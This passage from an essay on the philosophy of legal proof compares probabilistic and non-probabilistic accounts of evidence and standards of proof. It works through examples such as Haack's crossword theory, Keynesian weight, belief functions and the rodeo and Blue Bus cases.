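
Temple's essay does not discuss courts either, so what follows applies the method to a case that neither Temple nor Popper considered.

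A builder sues a homeowner for £5,000 for a garden wall. He testifies that she agreed to the price during a conversation at the house on 3 May. She testifies that in the same conversation he offered to build the wall for free, to make up for delays in finishing her kitchen. They put nothing in writing. The court must decide whether she agreed to pay, and the builder has the burden of proof.

Many familiar arguments are indecisive. The builder has a good reputation, and the homeowner hesitated under questioning, but both facts are compatible with either account. Cross-examination may produce a decisive argument. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, wrote that we should try hard to overthrow our own solutions, and that other people will supply the criticism if we don't. Supplying that criticism is part of an opposing lawyer's job.

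Suppose the homeowner says her brother was there and heard the offer, but his employer's records place him at work in Canada that day. If the records are right, her account is false as it stands. She may reply that she confused her brother with a neighbour. Deutsch warns against changing a theory only to rescue it, so the court should look for independent evidence that the neighbour was there. If it finds none and rejects her account, while the builder's account survives every criticism, the builder has a good case. So far the method gives sensible results without weights.

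Suppose that neither account contains such an error, so both survive. Temple's general advice is to use any idea that survives, or to set a more ambitious goal that fewer ideas can meet. The court can't just pick an account, but it can look for a harder test. The day after the conversation, the homeowner texted the builder to thank him for agreeing to do the wall and promised to "sort out the money" on Friday. She explains that she meant the last payment for the kitchen, which was due. Her explanation is possible, so her account survives this test too. If nothing else separates the accounts, the builder loses because he has the burden of proof.

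A court that weighed the message could reach the opposite result. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the homeowner would send such a message if she had agreed to pay for the wall, and a 15% chance if she had not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so if the odds were even beforehand, the builder's claim is now 80% likely to be true. In 100 such disputes, a court that required a decisive criticism of the homeowner's account would wrongly reject about 80 claims, while a court that weighed the message would wrongly uphold about 20.

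A supporter of Temple could say that the homeowner's account fails because it requires too much of a coincidence. The court would then have to decide how improbable a coincidence must be for an account to fail, and whether 15% is low enough. Any such cutoff is a breakpoint on a scale of probability. Temple's critic made the same complaint in general terms, calling decisiveness "disguised weighting" unless it means infallibility. Temple denied using likelihoods at all, but it is hard to see how the court could give the message any effect without them.

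Both accounts may also fail. Suppose a recording of the conversation shows that the two agreed to settle a price later. When every idea has failed, Temple recommends looking for new ones, choosing an easier goal or giving up. Here, the recording supplies a new account. If the law entitles the builder to a reasonable price for his work, and he has claimed one, the court can turn to the easier question of what that price would be. If not, he loses, because the homeowner never agreed to pay £5,000.

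Even refuting the homeowner's story would not have been enough for the builder to win, because the two might have misunderstood each other. He may have thought he had named a price, while she thought he had given her a gift.

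## Is the strength of evidence a probability at all?

Temple denies that arguments have degrees of strength. Other philosophers accept that evidence can be stronger or weaker, but deny that its strength obeys the rules of probability. If they are right, a court can still weigh evidence, but "more than 50% likely" wrongly describes what a claimant must show.

### Counting the tests a claim has survived

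In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed an alternative he called inductive probability. He modelled it on how scientists test a general statement. They list the circumstances that might make the statement false, starting with the most threatening. They then vary the first circumstance, then the first and second together, and so on. A statement that passes only the first two of four such tests gets a grade of 2 out of 4.

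In court, the general statements are mostly common sense, such as "a bystander who says she saw a van hit a cyclist is right". Suppose four things could make the bystander wrong, tested in this order: she was too far away, she confused the van with another one, she has a grudge against the driver, or somebody told her what to say. The evidence shows that she stood nearby and read the name on the van, but nobody asked her about a grudge, so her claim has grade 2. Evidence that nobody told her what to say wouldn't raise the grade, because each test includes all the earlier ones and a grudge hasn't been ruled out.

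A claim with grade 3 has better support than a claim with grade 2, but the grades don't measure how much better, so a court cannot add them. Two bystanders with grade 2 do not make a grade of 4, because neither has passed the harder tests. The second bystander helps by ruling out something that could have made the first one wrong, such as the grudge.

A claim with two parts takes the grade of the weaker part. If "the van hit her" has grade 2 and "the driver was careless" has grade 3, the claim that both are true has grade 2. This is the weakest-part rule that Cox's theorem has to exclude. It avoids the conjunction problem, but better evidence of carelessness would not help the cyclist.

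The rule for denials is also different. If the evidence gives a claim any grade above zero, it gives the claim's denial a grade of zero. With no relevant evidence, both grades are zero. Cohen objected that the ordinary rule, which makes the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, treats the parties as dividing a fixed quantity of merit. He thought a lawsuit was more like a contest in which each side presents the strongest case it can. Two defendants may have equally good cases even though one of the plaintiffs has a better case than the other. He also blamed the ordinary rule for allowing a plaintiff to win a lawsuit with only a statistic about gatecrashers at a rodeo.

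Log-weights can describe this kind of contest too. Suppose the defendants in two lawsuits have equally strong evidence, with a weight of −5 decibans in each case, while the plaintiff's evidence has a weight of +3 in the first and +10 in the second. Starting from even odds, the first plaintiff's claim ends up about 39% likely and the second's about 76%. Only the final probabilities of a claim and its denial have to add up to 1.

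Cohen's scale also makes it difficult to compare different kinds of evidence, because a grade depends on a list of tests and the lists differ between kinds. For example, it is unclear how a court should compare a bystander who has passed two tests out of four with a crash sensor that has passed three out of five.

### Haack's crossword

Susan Haack, a philosopher at the University of Miami, rejects probability for a different reason. In *Problems and Projects in the Theory (and Practice) of Evidence Law* (Haack, 2013), she compares evidence to a crossword puzzle. The clues correspond to what people see, hear and remember, and the completed entries to their other beliefs. A claim's warrant, her term for how well the evidence justifies it, depends on three things.

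| | In a crossword | In the cyclist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Support | How well an entry fits its clue and the entries that cross it | A scrape on the van fits well with a collision |
| Independent security | How reasonable the crossing entries are, leaving this one aside | A mechanic examined the scrape in good light |
| Comprehensiveness | How much of the crossword is complete | Nobody has checked the street's security camera |

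Evidence supports a claim if the two fit together in a good explanation. A claim has more warrant when the evidence for it is more secure, and less when the evidence against it is more secure. The American lawyer Schachtman quotes a 2011 draft in which Haack adds that more comprehensive evidence increases warrant only if the additional evidence is at least as favourable as the rest.

The theory allows beliefs to support one another, as crossing entries in a crossword do, but the beliefs as a whole must rest partly on experience. What counts as evidence also depends on facts about the world. For instance, the way a job applicant writes the letter "g" is relevant to his honesty only if handwriting really reveals character.

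Haack argues that the legal standards of proof are degrees of warrant. American judges tell jurors that the evidence must persuade them a claim is more probably true than not, so a strong feeling is not enough. She adds that a statistic presented at trial is not a degree of proof. These are good objections to treating the standard as personal confidence or a bare frequency, but they have less force against evidential probability, which is neither.

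### Can degrees of warrant be put in order?

If one body of evidence is better than another in all three respects, it provides more warrant. But one might support a claim more strongly while the other is more comprehensive. Haack does not expect a single ranking to cover such cases, so she also rejects a numerical scale. Her difficulty resembles Temple's about comparing a garden with a swimming pool, because there is no fixed rate at which extra comprehensiveness makes up for weaker support.

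Defenders of probability reply that they can represent all three dimensions. The likelihood ratio measures support. A Bayesian network can represent independent security by including the possibility that a report is wrong. Suppose a fresh scrape has a probability of 40% if the van hit the cyclist and 20% if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 2. The court's only evidence of the scrape is a mechanic's report. He would report a scrape 90% of the time if there was one and 30% of the time if there was not. His report then has a probability of 54% if the van hit her and 42% if it did not, so the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3.

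Comprehensiveness is harder to represent as a probability. Missing evidence can itself be a clue, for example if the driver deleted a recording. But if nobody has looked at the security camera, a probability of 86% doesn't show that the evidence is incomplete.

The historian Richard Carrier claims that every correct theory of knowledge, including Haack's, is a version of Bayes' theorem. When he is uncertain about a probability, he gives it a range. However, ranges cannot always be ranked either. A claim that is 40% to 70% likely is neither clearly more nor clearly less likely than one that is 50% to 60% likely. A probabilist who uses ranges therefore has to accept some of the gaps in ordering that Haack describes.

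### When there is no evidence either way

Suppose a dispute depends on whether a merchant signed a deed in the morning or the afternoon two centuries ago, and no record mentions the time. Haack would say that neither claim has any warrant. But if he certainly signed it at one of those two times, the probabilities of the two claims must add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more.

Carrier has two replies. The first is that people can have good reasons for a belief without specific evidence. If two thirds of the cars that disappear from a street are stolen and the rest are towed, an owner whose car is gone can reasonably think theft twice as likely as towing. This does not answer Haack, because she would count such general knowledge as evidence.

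His second reply is that if there is no evidence, "neither claim has any warrant" just means each has a probability of 50%. This gives the right verdict in the merchant's case, since a party who must prove either claim loses. But 50% is also the probability of heads on a coin that someone has tested with 10,000 tosses, and in that case there is plenty of evidence. Dempster–Shafer belief functions can distinguish the two cases.

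The reply also fails when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose the merchant signed the deed in York, Leeds or Hull, and no evidence favours one town over the others. If each town has a probability of one third, "he did not sign it in York" is 67% likely, which is enough to prove it under the threshold reading. A probabilist can say that the list of three towns is evidence, but few people would think it proved anything about York. Haack's theory gives the more sensible answer.

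### Does combined evidence break the rules?

Haack's remaining argument, in the draft that Schachtman quotes, is that two claims together may have more warrant than either has separately. Probability theory doesn't allow this, and it is hard to see why a theory of warrant should. "The van hit her and the driver was on the phone" cannot be better established than "the van hit her", because anything that proved the first statement would also prove the second.

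According to Wright's *Haack on Legal Proof* (2018), Haack's 2014 book *Evidence Matters* contains a more plausible version. In the book, she says that several items of evidence together may give a claim more warrant than any one of them alone. She had made this point about scientific evidence in *Warrant, Causation, and the Atomism of Evidence Law* (2008), where she criticised American courts for screening each expert's testimony separately.

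She is right, but probability theory agrees with her. The rule that a conjunction is less probable than its parts applies to claims, not to the support that items of evidence give to one claim. Carrier cites an example from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Somebody draws a number from 1 to 100, and two witnesses who have not conferred both say that it was 2. One witness tells the truth 90% of the time and the other 70%. The probability that the number was 2 would be 90% on the first witness's word alone and 70% on the second's. With both, it is more than 99.9%, because two liars choosing at random would rarely choose the same false number.

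Laplace's example also shows a mistake in one of Wright's arguments. Wright, an American law professor who largely agrees with Haack, imagines an event at which only one of 1,000 spectators bought a ticket. The ticket collector identifies one spectator as the buyer, and there is 98% confidence in his testimony. Wright says that Bayes' theorem still makes it over 95% likely that this spectator did not buy a ticket, which seems absurd.

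Wright's calculation assumes the collector had a 2% chance of wrongly choosing this spectator. But a collector who made a mistake could have chosen any of 999 people, so his chance of wrongly choosing this one is about 1 in 50,000. Using that figure in Bayes' theorem gives a 98% probability that the spectator did buy the ticket. Wright's calculation would be correct if someone had asked the collector only about this spectator, and the collector wrongly said yes to 2% of people without tickets.

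### Sacco and Vanzetti

In 1921 a Massachusetts jury convicted two Italian anarchists, Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, of murdering two men during a payroll robbery. The state executed them in 1927, and their guilt is still disputed. Jay Kadane and David Schum later wrote a book analyzing the evidence with probability theory. *The Embedded Epistemologist* (Haack, 2012) argues that Haack's own theory handles the case better.

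Carrier reports Haack's main objections. Kadane and Schum offer several very different conclusions, each of which follows consistently from different starting judgements. Haack concludes that obeying the rules of probability does not make a belief reasonable. She also calls the mathematics "mostly decorative", because the numbers that go into it are experts' personal judgements.

Haack prefers the reasoning of Felix Frankfurter, a law professor who later joined the US Supreme Court. One witness had identified a man she saw in a car. Frankfurter noted that the car was so far away and moving so fast that she was very unlikely to have seen him well enough to identify him. In Haack's terms, the witness's testimony would strongly support the claim that the man was there if she had seen him clearly, but the belief that she had was insecure, given what people know about eyesight.

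Carrier answers that Frankfurter's point corrects the numbers without affecting the method. Suppose a juror first thinks the witness was nine times as likely to identify the man if he was in the car as if he was not. If nobody could recognise a face in those conditions, she was about equally likely to identify him either way, so the ratio falls to about 1 and her testimony hardly changes the odds that he was in the car.

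Haack is right that a consistent calculation can start from bad judgements, but her own method also depends on judgement. Two jurors who accept all three of her dimensions can still disagree about how well the witness could see. Her theory helps them recognise that they should ask this question, and they can use the ratio to see how much the answer matters.

### Collins and the DNA match

Haack's other main example is *People v. Collins*, in which the prosecutor multiplied the frequencies of a couple's features to get 1 in 12 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the figures he used: 1 in 10 for a man with a beard, 1 in 4 for a moustache, 1 in 3 for a woman with blond hair, 1 in 10 for a ponytail, 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car, and 1 in 10 for a yellow convertible.

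Even if the product had been correct, it would have been the probability that a random couple matched the description, not the probability that the Collinses were innocent. If the other evidence had put the probability of their guilt at only 1 in 6 million, the match would have raised it to about 67%. That would satisfy the preponderance standard but fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

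Haack rightly warns that probability can tempt people to forget that a statistic is just one item of evidence, and the jury in *Collins* needed that warning. But a court using Bayes' theorem must also combine the statistic with everything else it knows. Probability theory also explains why multiplying the features' probabilities was wrong, so the case is evidence only against misusing probability.

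In a similar English case, Raymond Easton's DNA matched a sample from a robbery, and the chance of a coincidental match was very small. Haack points out that Easton had advanced Parkinson's disease and was physically incapable of the crime, so the statistic could not be the degree of proof. Schachtman replies that Bayes' theorem accounts for his illness through the prior odds. Suppose the match was ten million times as probable if Easton was the robber as it was if he was not, but his illness put the prior odds that he was the robber at 1 to a billion. After the match, the odds would still be only 1 to 100.

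Wright thinks Haack still gives statistics too much importance. Haack holds that any increase in the risk of a disease after exposure to a chemical is some evidence that the chemical caused a particular patient's illness. In an interview, she said that a risk 200 times as high would be strong evidence by itself. Wright replies that such figures can show that a chemical is capable of causing the disease, but give no information about whether it did so in this patient. If a jar contains 95 blue marbles and 5 red ones, people should bet on drawing a blue one, but nobody will pay out until someone has looked at the marble. That is true of bets, but courts often have to decide a case without being able to check what happened.

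### When is a civil claim proved?

Haack explains what makes evidence better or worse, but a judge also needs to know how good it has to be. The Spanish legal philosopher Daniel González Lagier (2020), in *Philosophy, the World, Life and the Law*, argues that her theory cannot provide a precise standard of proof. Degrees of warrant do not fall into a single order, so nobody can mark a point above which a claim is proved. The law can still set out what makes a belief well justified, using vague phrases such as "high degree of support", and require judges to give reasons. González Lagier accepts this conclusion, though other legal philosophers, such as Larry Laudan and Jordi Ferrer, have called for more precise standards.

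The vagueness is a particular problem for the preponderance standard. On a probability scale, "more likely than not" means above 50%, but warrant has no such midpoint. A claim may have more warrant than its denial even though both have very little. Haack, as quoted by Carrier, says it is "not enough that one party produce better evidence than the other". On her account, the evidence must warrant the claim to the required degree, but her three dimensions do not specify that degree for civil cases.

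The argument from the harm of errors also depends on probability. Carrier similarly argues that a court that does not treat warrant as a probability cannot predict how often its standard will lead to mistakes. Haack accepts that a better-warranted claim is more likely to be true, but a court cannot tell which standard would do the least harm unless it can estimate how much more likely.

Wright suggests that the civil standard requires a minimal degree of belief, justified by the evidence, that the claim is true. He cites a 1926 Vermont case in which the court approved a verdict for a plaintiff if the jurors' belief in her claim was "only the slightest degree greater" than their belief in its denial. This gives jurors something to apply. But if they compare a claim with its denial and find for whichever is even slightly stronger, the test is almost the same as "more likely than not". Wright's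 version differs mainly in requiring jurors to believe the claim.

The two approaches can therefore lead to different advice in the cyclist's case. Her evidence made her claim 86% likely, so she wins on the threshold reading even if nobody has checked the security camera. On Haack's theory, the unchecked camera weakens her case, but the theory does not settle whether that is enough for her to lose.

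## Does it matter how much evidence there is?

The cyclist's claim is 86% likely, although nobody has checked the street's security camera. It would still be 86% likely if somebody had checked and found the camera broken. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) distinguished the balance of the evidence, which determines how probable a claim is, from the amount of relevant evidence, which he called its weight.

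Keynes compared two urns. The first contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and the second contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but we know more about the first.

The probability of drawing a white ball starts at 50% for both urns, but that number doesn't show how the probability will change after somebody draws a ball and puts it back. If the ball is white, the probability that the next one will be white stays at 50% for the half-black urn. For the unknown urn, it rises to about 67% if every mixture was equally likely at the start.

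Keynes held that relevant new evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability. He wrote that, metaphorically, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference. Suppose two more bystanders come forward, each as reliable as the first. One blames the defendant's van and the other says it was a different van. Their testimony cancels out, so the claim is still 86% likely, but the court has more evidence.

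Keynesian weight is always the same for a claim and its denial, so it cannot show which party should win. It is also hard to measure. One body of evidence clearly has more weight than another if it includes everything in the other plus something else relevant. Otherwise, Keynes thought it was often impossible to compare their weights.

Leggatt calls a similar property the "adequacy" of the evidence, and illustrates it with a jar of 100 black and white marbles. He compares a sample of 20 marbles, of which 13 (65%) are black, with a sample of 70, of which 40 (57%) are black. He says the larger sample makes it less probable that most of the marbles in the jar are black, because a smaller share of it is black, but gives a more substantial basis for the conclusion.

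The example doesn't work, because the proportion of black marbles in a sample is not the probability that most of the jar is black. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, that probability is about 92% after the smaller sample and 98% after the larger one. The example would work if the larger sample had instead contained 38 black marbles and 32 white ones. The probability would then have been about 88%, which is lower than 92% even though the court would have had more evidence.

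### When should a court stop looking?

Keynes was unsure whether weight had "much practical significance". People should often gather more information before they act, but he saw no clear principle for deciding when to stop. But *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that his later *General Theory*, the economics book he is best known for, distinguishes "very uncertain" from "very improbable" and refers readers to his earlier chapter on weight.

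The cost of mistakes partly answers his question. If the cyclist claims £10,000 and the court finds for her at 86%, there is a 14% chance that the money goes to the wrong party, an expected loss of £1,400. A camera recording that would settle the matter is therefore worth up to £1,400. For a claim of £500, it would be worth at most £70. On this reasoning, further evidence is valuable only if it might change the verdict.

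### Who should pay for missing evidence?

Dale Nance, an American law professor, develops Keynes's distinction into a theory of proof in *The Burdens of Proof*. Nance thinks a court should first ask whether the evidence is as complete as the parties could reasonably have made it, taking into account the cost of obtaining more. If it is, the fact-finder compares the probabilities in the usual way. The theory sets no fixed minimum amount of evidence, so a dispute over a handshake may need much less evidence than a dispute over a drug's side effects.

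According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, Nance would have the judge, not the jury, require a party to produce missing evidence and make a finding of fact against that party if it fails to do so. The judge would hold the missing camera recording against the cyclist if she could easily have obtained it, or against the driver if he had the only copy and deleted it.

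Some defenders of legal probabilism would treat the missing recording as evidence instead. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the driver would delete it if his van had hit the cyclist, and a 10% chance if it had not. The deletion then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds on her claim from 6:1 to 24:1, a probability of 96%. Nance objects that such an inference is arbitrary when the court knows nothing about the missing evidence, and here the court could only guess at the 40% and the 10%.

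An adverse finding doesn't require that guess, and it gives future litigants a reason to keep their records. But it can also produce a verdict that the court has good reason to think is wrong. For example, a claimant who carelessly failed to request a recording might lose even though the other evidence makes the claim 98% likely. If the missing evidence still exists, a judge can reduce this problem by ordering the party to produce it before the trial ends.

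Sometimes nobody is to blame for the missing evidence. Suppose lightning destroyed the recording before anybody could ask for it. The parties have done all they reasonably could, so on Nance's theory the court decides the case on the remaining evidence and the cyclist wins at 86%. Critics may object that this lets a claimant win on very little evidence if nobody could have found more.

But if a flood destroyed most of the records and the remaining evidence makes a claim 60% likely, a court that rejects the claim because the evidence is thin is more likely to be wrong than one that upholds it. This supports Nance's view, provided that the court can estimate that probability accurately from so little evidence.

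### Stability under further evidence

Another approach is to ask how much the probability would change if the court learned more. Legal scholars call a probability resilient if further evidence is unlikely to change it much. The probability of drawing a white ball from the half-black urn is very resilient because no number of draws will change it.

In *Expert Evidence, “Naked Statistics” and Standards of Proof*, Ward (2016) explains that weight and resilience are closely related but not identical. Testing a coin exhaustively may leave the probability of heads at one half while making us more confident in that figure. However, Ward cites work by David Hamer showing that extra evidence can make a probability less resilient.

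The unknown urn illustrates this. Suppose we learn that all its balls are the same colour, but not which colour. We now know more about the urn, but the probability of drawing a white ball is still 50%. If we then drew a white ball, the probability that the next one is white would rise to 100%, instead of 67%.

Resilience matters when a court decides whether to look for more evidence. It is less suitable as a test for the final verdict, because a probability could be very unstable in principle even when no further evidence exists. A probability can also be unstable without putting the verdict in doubt. If further evidence might lower the probability of a claim from 99% to 80%, the claimant would still win under the ordinary standard.

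A lack of resilience does not favour either party. Ward gives the example of an expert who uses limited data to estimate how many people own shoes with a particular sole. The estimate may be too high or too low, and a judge who distrusts it may not know which way to adjust it. If the law required only claimants to show a resilient probability, it would raise the standard of proof for them.

### Leaving some belief uncommitted

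The theory of belief functions represents missing evidence differently. Linköping University's *Other probabilistic accounts for beliefs* traces it to a 1968 article by the statistician Arthur Dempster and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer. The theory gives one number for how strongly the evidence supports a claim and another for how strongly it supports the claim's denial. If the two add up to less than 1, the remainder is uncommitted. With no evidence, both numbers are 0 and the uncommitted remainder is 1.

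Clermont uses this theory to interpret the preponderance standard in *Trial by Traditional Probability, Relative Plausibility, or Belief Function?* (2015). In his example, three witnesses say that Tom committed a crime. One is fairly credible. Another probably saw a different man at a different time, which weakens the case against Tom but is no evidence that he is innocent. The third may be covering up for somebody else, which slightly supports Tom's innocence. Clermont assigns 0.5 to the belief that Tom did it and 0.2 to the belief that he did not, and leaves 0.3 uncommitted.

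Clermont argues that a civil court should ignore uncommitted belief and ask whether it believes the claim more than it disbelieves it. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* (Clermont, 2018) gives the example of a plaintiff who wins when the court's belief in her claim is 0.4 and its disbelief is 0.2. A juror could find for her without being willing to bet on her claim, because betting requires dividing all the uncommitted belief between the two outcomes.

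Dempster's rule combines independent evidence into such numbers. Suppose a plaintiff's witness supports her claim and has a reliability of 0.6. There is then a 0.6 chance that we can rely on his testimony and a 0.4 chance that it gives no information, in which case the claim may still be true. A defence witness with a reliability of 0.5 contradicts him.

| Plaintiff's witness | Defence witness | Chance | Result | Final share |
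|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Supports the claim | 0.43 |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Supports its denial | 0.29 |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Uncommitted | 0.29 |
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Impossible | None |

The witnesses contradict each other, so they cannot both be reliable. The rule therefore removes the 0.3 assigned to that case and divides the other figures by the remaining 0.7. The plaintiff wins by 0.43 to 0.29, even though the belief in her claim is below one half.

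This departs less from the threshold reading than it seems to. Splitting the uncommitted belief equally between the parties raises the plaintiff's share to about 0.57 but cannot change who is ahead, so Clermont's rule always gives the same verdict as making that split and requiring more than 50%. A court using Bayes' theorem would also reach 57% here if it started from even odds and assumed that an unreliable witness was equally likely to support either side.

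The two readings can differ when there are more than two possibilities. In the merchant's case, no evidence favoured York, Leeds or Hull. Belief functions can give zero belief both to "he signed the deed in York" and to "he did not sign it in York", so neither claim is proved. This avoids the strange result that the second claim is 67% likely and therefore proved.

The difference is harder to defend in the earlier example of the fire. The plaintiff's account had a probability of 0.4, the defendant's had 0.3, and causes that nobody had raised made up the remaining 0.3. Clermont argues that mere possibilities should count as uncommitted, since otherwise a plaintiff would have to disprove endless alternatives. If so, the plaintiff wins by 0.4 to 0.3. But if these probabilities are accurate, courts that upheld 100 such claims would be wrong in 60 of them.

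Clermont says his rule keeps the expected loss from errors low. To show this, he rescales the two beliefs to add up to 1 and treats the results as probabilities, so 0.4 and 0.3 in the fire case become 57% and 43%. He therefore assumes that the uncommitted part would divide between the parties in the same proportion as the rest, which may not be true. In the fire case, all the unmentioned causes favour the defendant.

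Clermont also thinks conflicting evidence should leave some belief uncommitted, but Dempster's rule doesn't always do this. If a witness with a reliability of 0.99 contradicts one with a reliability of 0.98, the rule gives about 0.66 to the first witness's side and 0.33 to the second's, and leaves less than 0.01 uncommitted. Clermont does not depend on the rule, because he allows fact-finders to combine the evidence intuitively before they compare their beliefs. But his proposal gives them little help deciding how much belief to leave uncommitted.

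### What if there is hardly any evidence?

Suppose a plaintiff's only evidence is an ambiguous note, which supports a belief of 0.1 in her claim, and nothing supports the defendant. If we simply compare the two beliefs, she wins by 0.1 to 0, even though the remaining 0.9 is assigned to neither side. Rescaling the two beliefs to add up to 1 would even make her claim 100% likely.

Clermont answers that such a claim may never reach the jury. An American judge can end a case if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, and Clermont thinks the plaintiff must show at least a "reasonable possibility" that her claim is true. This is the second-lowest grade on his seven-point verbal scale, above "slightest possibility". If the note doesn't show this much, she loses. If it does and nothing supports the defendant, Clermont accepts that the jury may find for her "even on such thin evidence".

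This rules out trivial evidence, but the comparison of beliefs does not. In *Staying Faithful to the Standards of Proof*, Clermont (2019) complains that if a court starts from even odds, a "feather's weight" of evidence could let the plaintiff win. His own comparison has the same problem because it starts from zero on both sides. He solves it with a separate minimum, which a supporter of the threshold reading could also adopt.

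Clermont's standard of proof for criminal cases does include a minimum. Belief in guilt must exceed 0.5, which limits how much belief can remain uncommitted, and there must be no reasonable possibility of innocence. He doesn't require this in civil cases because the evidence is often incomplete and the court still has to choose between the parties.

Nance would ask why the note is the only evidence. If the plaintiff could have called the person who wrote it but chose not to, the judge could find against her no matter how probable a reasonable jury might find her claim. If the writer is dead and there is no other evidence, the court would have to decide how probable the claim is, given the note and the court's general knowledge. That probability could be well below one half, even though no evidence specifically supports the defendant.

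### What is the burden of proof for?

Leggatt doubts that judges ever find an exact tie, though textbooks often describe the burden of proof as a way of breaking ties. The only tribunal he has found that reported a tie was in *Morris v London Iron and Steel*, and he thinks it could not tell what had happened. When that case reached the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice May said that judges should make findings of fact where they can, but that in an exceptional case a judge may have to say "I just do not know".

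The leading English authority is *The Popi M* (1985), about a ship that sank in calm weather in the Mediterranean after water flooded the engine room. The owners claimed on their insurance, arguing that the ship had hit a submerged submarine. The insurers blamed wear and tear, which the policy did not cover. The trial judge thought a submarine very improbable, but he had effectively ruled out the insurers' detailed explanation. He therefore accepted the submarine explanation as more likely than some unexplained form of wear and tear.

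The House of Lords reversed his decision. Lord Brandon explained that a judge faced with two improbable theories can hold that the party with the burden has not proved its case, rather than choose between them. The threshold reading supports this result. A submarine could be the most likely specific explanation and still be less likely than all the others combined, including causes nobody could identify because the ship lay in deep water.

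Leggatt draws a broader conclusion. He thinks the standard of proof concerns how probable a claim is, while the burden of proof concerns whether the evidence is adequate to judge its probability. Evidence may have too many gaps, or be too unreliable or unspecific, for a judge to say reasonably either that a claim is more likely true or that it is more likely false. The party who needs the finding then loses. Leggatt considers this fair because that party is responsible for bringing enough evidence. (He also applies this reasoning to claims that rest on a statistic alone.)

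If every claim had an exact evidential probability, the burden of proof would matter only when that probability was exactly one half. Leggatt's account makes more sense if the evidence sometimes supports only a range of probabilities. In the cyclist's case, a judge who put the starting probability between 5% and 30% would end up between about 24% and 72%. The judge could not say whether her claim was more likely than not, so the cyclist would lose because she had the burden of proof.

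Clermont similarly treats equal balance as a range rather than a single point, because people cannot distinguish 49% from 51%. He adds that close cases are common at trial because parties tend to settle the clear ones. If so, the burden of proof would decide cases much more often than Leggatt expects, since Leggatt thinks cases with inadequate evidence are rare.

Leggatt bases the civil standard on sharing the risk of error equally, but using the burden to decide cases when judges cannot tell who is right places the whole risk on the party who has it. That is easier to justify when this party could have found better evidence than when nobody could. It is hardest to justify when the other side destroyed the evidence. If the driver deleted the only recording of the collision, the court's uncertainty is his fault, and a rule like Nance's would make him, rather than the cyclist, bear the consequences.

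## Why does a strong statistic seem too little to win a case?

On the threshold reading, a plaintiff can win with only a statistic if it makes her claim more than 50% likely. Most people who write about proof think she should lose. Such a statistic is usually called naked statistical evidence, meaning evidence about the make-up of a group, offered alone to prove a fact about one member. Two imaginary cases dominate the debate.

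L. Jonathan Cohen devised the first in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid for admission. The organisers issued no tickets, so no spectator can prove that he paid. The organisers sue one spectator. Since 501 of the 1,000 did not pay, the probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, and on the threshold reading the organisers win. They could then sue the other 999 people and win every time, collecting 1,000 admission fees on top of the 499 they already have.

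A larger margin does not make this much easier to accept. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, the philosopher Lewis Ross uses a version in which only 300 people paid, so each spectator is 70% likely to be a gatecrasher.

The second case is the Blue Bus case, which *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) traces to the American law professor Laurence Tribe. A negligently driven blue bus injures a pedestrian, who cannot tell which company it belonged to. Her only evidence is that the defendant company runs 80% of the blue buses in town. Courts often rely on witnesses who are no more than 80% reliable, so it is puzzling that the pedestrian should lose.

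Refusing to act on the statistic adds far more mistakes in the pedestrian case than in the rodeo case. If 100 pedestrians sued on the same evidence, courts would make about 20 mistakes by upholding all the claims and about 80 by rejecting them all. In the rodeo case, they would make 499 by upholding every claim and 501 by rejecting every claim.

### Two Massachusetts cases

In September 1934 Upham Sargent, an experienced traveller aged 21, set off to kayak down the Nottaway River in Canada. Nobody saw him again. Local people found his paddle beside a whirlpool that October and part of the kayak the following May. His father claimed $5,000 on an accident insurance policy, but the trial judge directed a verdict for the insurer without letting the jury decide.

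A majority of Massachusetts's highest court reversed that decision. Justice Lummus (1940), in *Sargent v. Massachusetts Accident Co*, wrote that a party does not prove a claim just because "mathematically the chances somewhat favor" it. For example, if most cars made in a given year are coloured and the rest are black, that does not justify finding that an unidentified car from that year is coloured. The evidence must produce "actual belief" in the truth of the claim.

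Sargent's father won under this test although nobody had seen the accident. Some of his evidence was general. A geologist who had never travelled through the river's rapids testified that nobody could take a loaded kayak down them without drowning. The paddle and the wreckage connected this opinion to Sargent.

The court applied the same test in the case on which Tribe based the Blue Bus example. At about 1 a.m. one day in February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the sole franchise for a bus line on that street. Its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour run, so one of its buses should have been travelling the route in the right direction at the time of the accident.

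Smith lost without her case going to the jury. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, Justice Spalding (1945) pointed out that private or chartered buses could also use the street. He wrote that the chances at most "somewhat favor" her claim, and that this was not enough. Nobody had given the court a percentage, so the decision leaves open whether a jury could act on a figure of 80% or 99%.

Leggatt agrees that market share is too little evidence to win the Blue Bus case. He thinks it leaves out too much relevant information and is not specific enough. In his view, the claimant needs something like routes and timetables to establish whose buses should have been on that street at that time. Betty Smith had this kind of evidence and still lost, so either she should have won or what Leggatt suggests is not enough.

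The "actual belief" test does not resolve the puzzle either. It requires the evidence to convince the fact-finder, but it does not explain why a witness who is 80% reliable should be more convincing than an 80% statistic.

### Asbestos and the doubling of risk

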